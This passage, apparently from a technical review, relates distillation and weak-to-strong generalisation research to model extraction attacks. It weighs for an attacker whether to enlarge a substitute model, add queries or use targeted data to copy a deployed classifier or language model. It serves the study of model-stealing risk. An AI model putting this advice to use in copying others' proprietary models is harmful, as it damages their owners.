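The kind of data also mattered. One experiment used teachers trained on half of CIFAR-100 and compared students trained on that half, the other half, or both. Students trained on new images agreed with the teacher more often but were less accurate than those trained on the teacher's own images, and students trained on both did best. This supports the idea, which Oliynyk and colleagues did not test, that images the target has not seen are better for learning its particular behaviour. Adding random noise or pictures of house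 numbers made the students worse by every measure. Shafran and colleagues found that house numbers helped, but their attacker had only 500 original images, while these students had the full training set.

High agreement between a student and its teacher was also weak evidence of successful copying, because students trained to imitate a different teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

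### A stronger base model or more imitation data

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, compared the effects of model size and the amount of imitation data on language models. They fine-tuned public models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT, then tested them on factual knowledge, coding and general problem-solving. More imitation data brought little improvement and sometimes made the models worse, while a larger base model steadily improved the results.

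Human raters at first judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, because the copies had picked up its confident, well-organised style, but many of their facts were wrong. Image copies trained on generated pictures can also seem better to an attacker than they are.

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that improving the base model is the better approach, but their results were different on a narrower task. They used ChatGPT to write about 6,000 short factual questions and answers, and trained some models on those alone. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

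| Model | Without imitation | Broad conversations | Targeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

Without imitation, increasing the model from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised its score by 3 points. Training on the targeted questions added 5 points for the smaller model and 7 for the larger one, while training on the much bigger set of broad conversations lowered both scores. Targeted data therefore helped more than the increase in size here. Copying an image classifier resembles the targeted case because the attacker wants only one skill.

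Gudibande and colleagues used size as a stand-in for the quality of the base model, so they can't tell whether more parameters or better pretraining made the difference. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was GPT-2, and the other two were LLaMA models, which had different training data. They also conclude that companies that fine-tune a public model on private data are more exposed to imitation than companies with a stronger base model of their own, and this applies directly to classifiers.

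### Students stronger than their teachers

Standard distillation has little to say about a student that is more capable than its teacher, but research on weak-to-strong generalisation studies exactly that. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong language models on the answers of weak ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

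(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score of the strong model trained on true labels − weak teacher's score)

If the weak teacher scores 60% and the strong model would score 90% when trained on true labels, a student that scores 75% has recovered half of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on the answers of a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. The strong model already had much of the ability it needed, and the weak labels mainly served to specify the task. In chess puzzles, however, the share recovered fell as the student grew, and in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

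This gives a thief a strong reason to use a more capable substitute, since it can end up better than the target. It is also a warning for an attacker on reconnaissance, because a more capable substitute may reproduce fewer of the target's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. The copies of SimpleNet described earlier show the same pattern.

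When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as it began to learn the teacher's errors. On the language tasks, stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap. Finding that peak requires true labels, which many attackers lack.

Later work supports this account. Busbridge and colleagues found that a student larger than its teacher could beat it only with limited distillation data. With enough tokens, the student's loss rose back towards the teacher's. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on such a student's performance and concludes that it should avoid too much training on the teacher's weak labels. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount by which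 the two disagree, and in that setting a perfectly faithful copy could not improve on the target.

The effect of student size depends on the training data. A strong student trained on few of the target's labels may become a better classifier than the target, but with many labels it may become a more faithful copy, including the target's errors. It can learn those errors only if the labels contain them, and a target's labels for its own training images usually contain very few.

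Work from 2026 has concentrated instead on where the student's training examples come from. Song and Zheng survey methods in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher corrects them. This matters for language models because each word depends on the words before it, so one early mistake can lead a student into text its training never covered. In the worst case, total error grows with the square of the number of decisions. An image classifier makes one decision per picture, so its errors don't build up this way. The closest equivalent to these methods in extraction is active learning.

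### What carries over to extraction

The general lessons of distillation research apply to copying a classifier better than its numbers do. A student's ability to learn matters more than its parameter count, and extra capacity can't make up for information the teacher doesn't provide. The scaling law's coefficients come from language models that started from random parameters and trained on billions of tokens, so an attacker with a pretrained ResNet and 45,000 labelled pictures can't use them to decide whether to add layers or queries. Busbridge and colleagues caution that distillation may behave differently outside language. They could not explain why their results on long training differed from those of Beyer and colleagues, who found in 2022 that very long distillation worked best for image classifiers.

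The law also predicts the student's loss on real text, which is closer to a measure of accuracy than of fidelity to the teacher. The law is therefore more relevant to an attacker who wants to steal a model's capability than to one who wants a faithful copy for planning further attacks.

Distillers and attackers also face different costs. Someone distilling a model pays for computing power, and in the worked example quadrupling the parameters costs roughly as much as quadrupling the data. An attacker who pays for each query, or can send only a limited number, can enlarge the substitute without sending more queries. If a larger substitute and more data were equally useful, the attacker should enlarge the substitute first.

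Hard labels discard much of the information that distillation relies on. When Busbridge and colleagues kept only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens, the student's loss rose by 0.11, which is more than the reduction from quadrupling the parameters in the worked example. Students trained on only the most likely token became overconfident. With more training data, their confidence became an even worse guide to whether they were right about real text, but a better guide to whether they matched the teacher's top choice. An attacker who wants only matching labels may therefore lose less from hard labels than one who also wants reliable probabilities. Hard labels also discard less information when the teacher has ten classes instead of 32,000 tokens.

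Copying a deployed classifier probably differs most from distillation research because the attacker lacks the original data. In the scaling study, teacher and student learned from separate parts of the same collection of web text, so every student had fresh data of the right kind. Stanton and colleagues' students usually had the teacher's own training images. Most attackers have neither, so these experiments can't show how much a larger substitute helps when the images don't suit the task.
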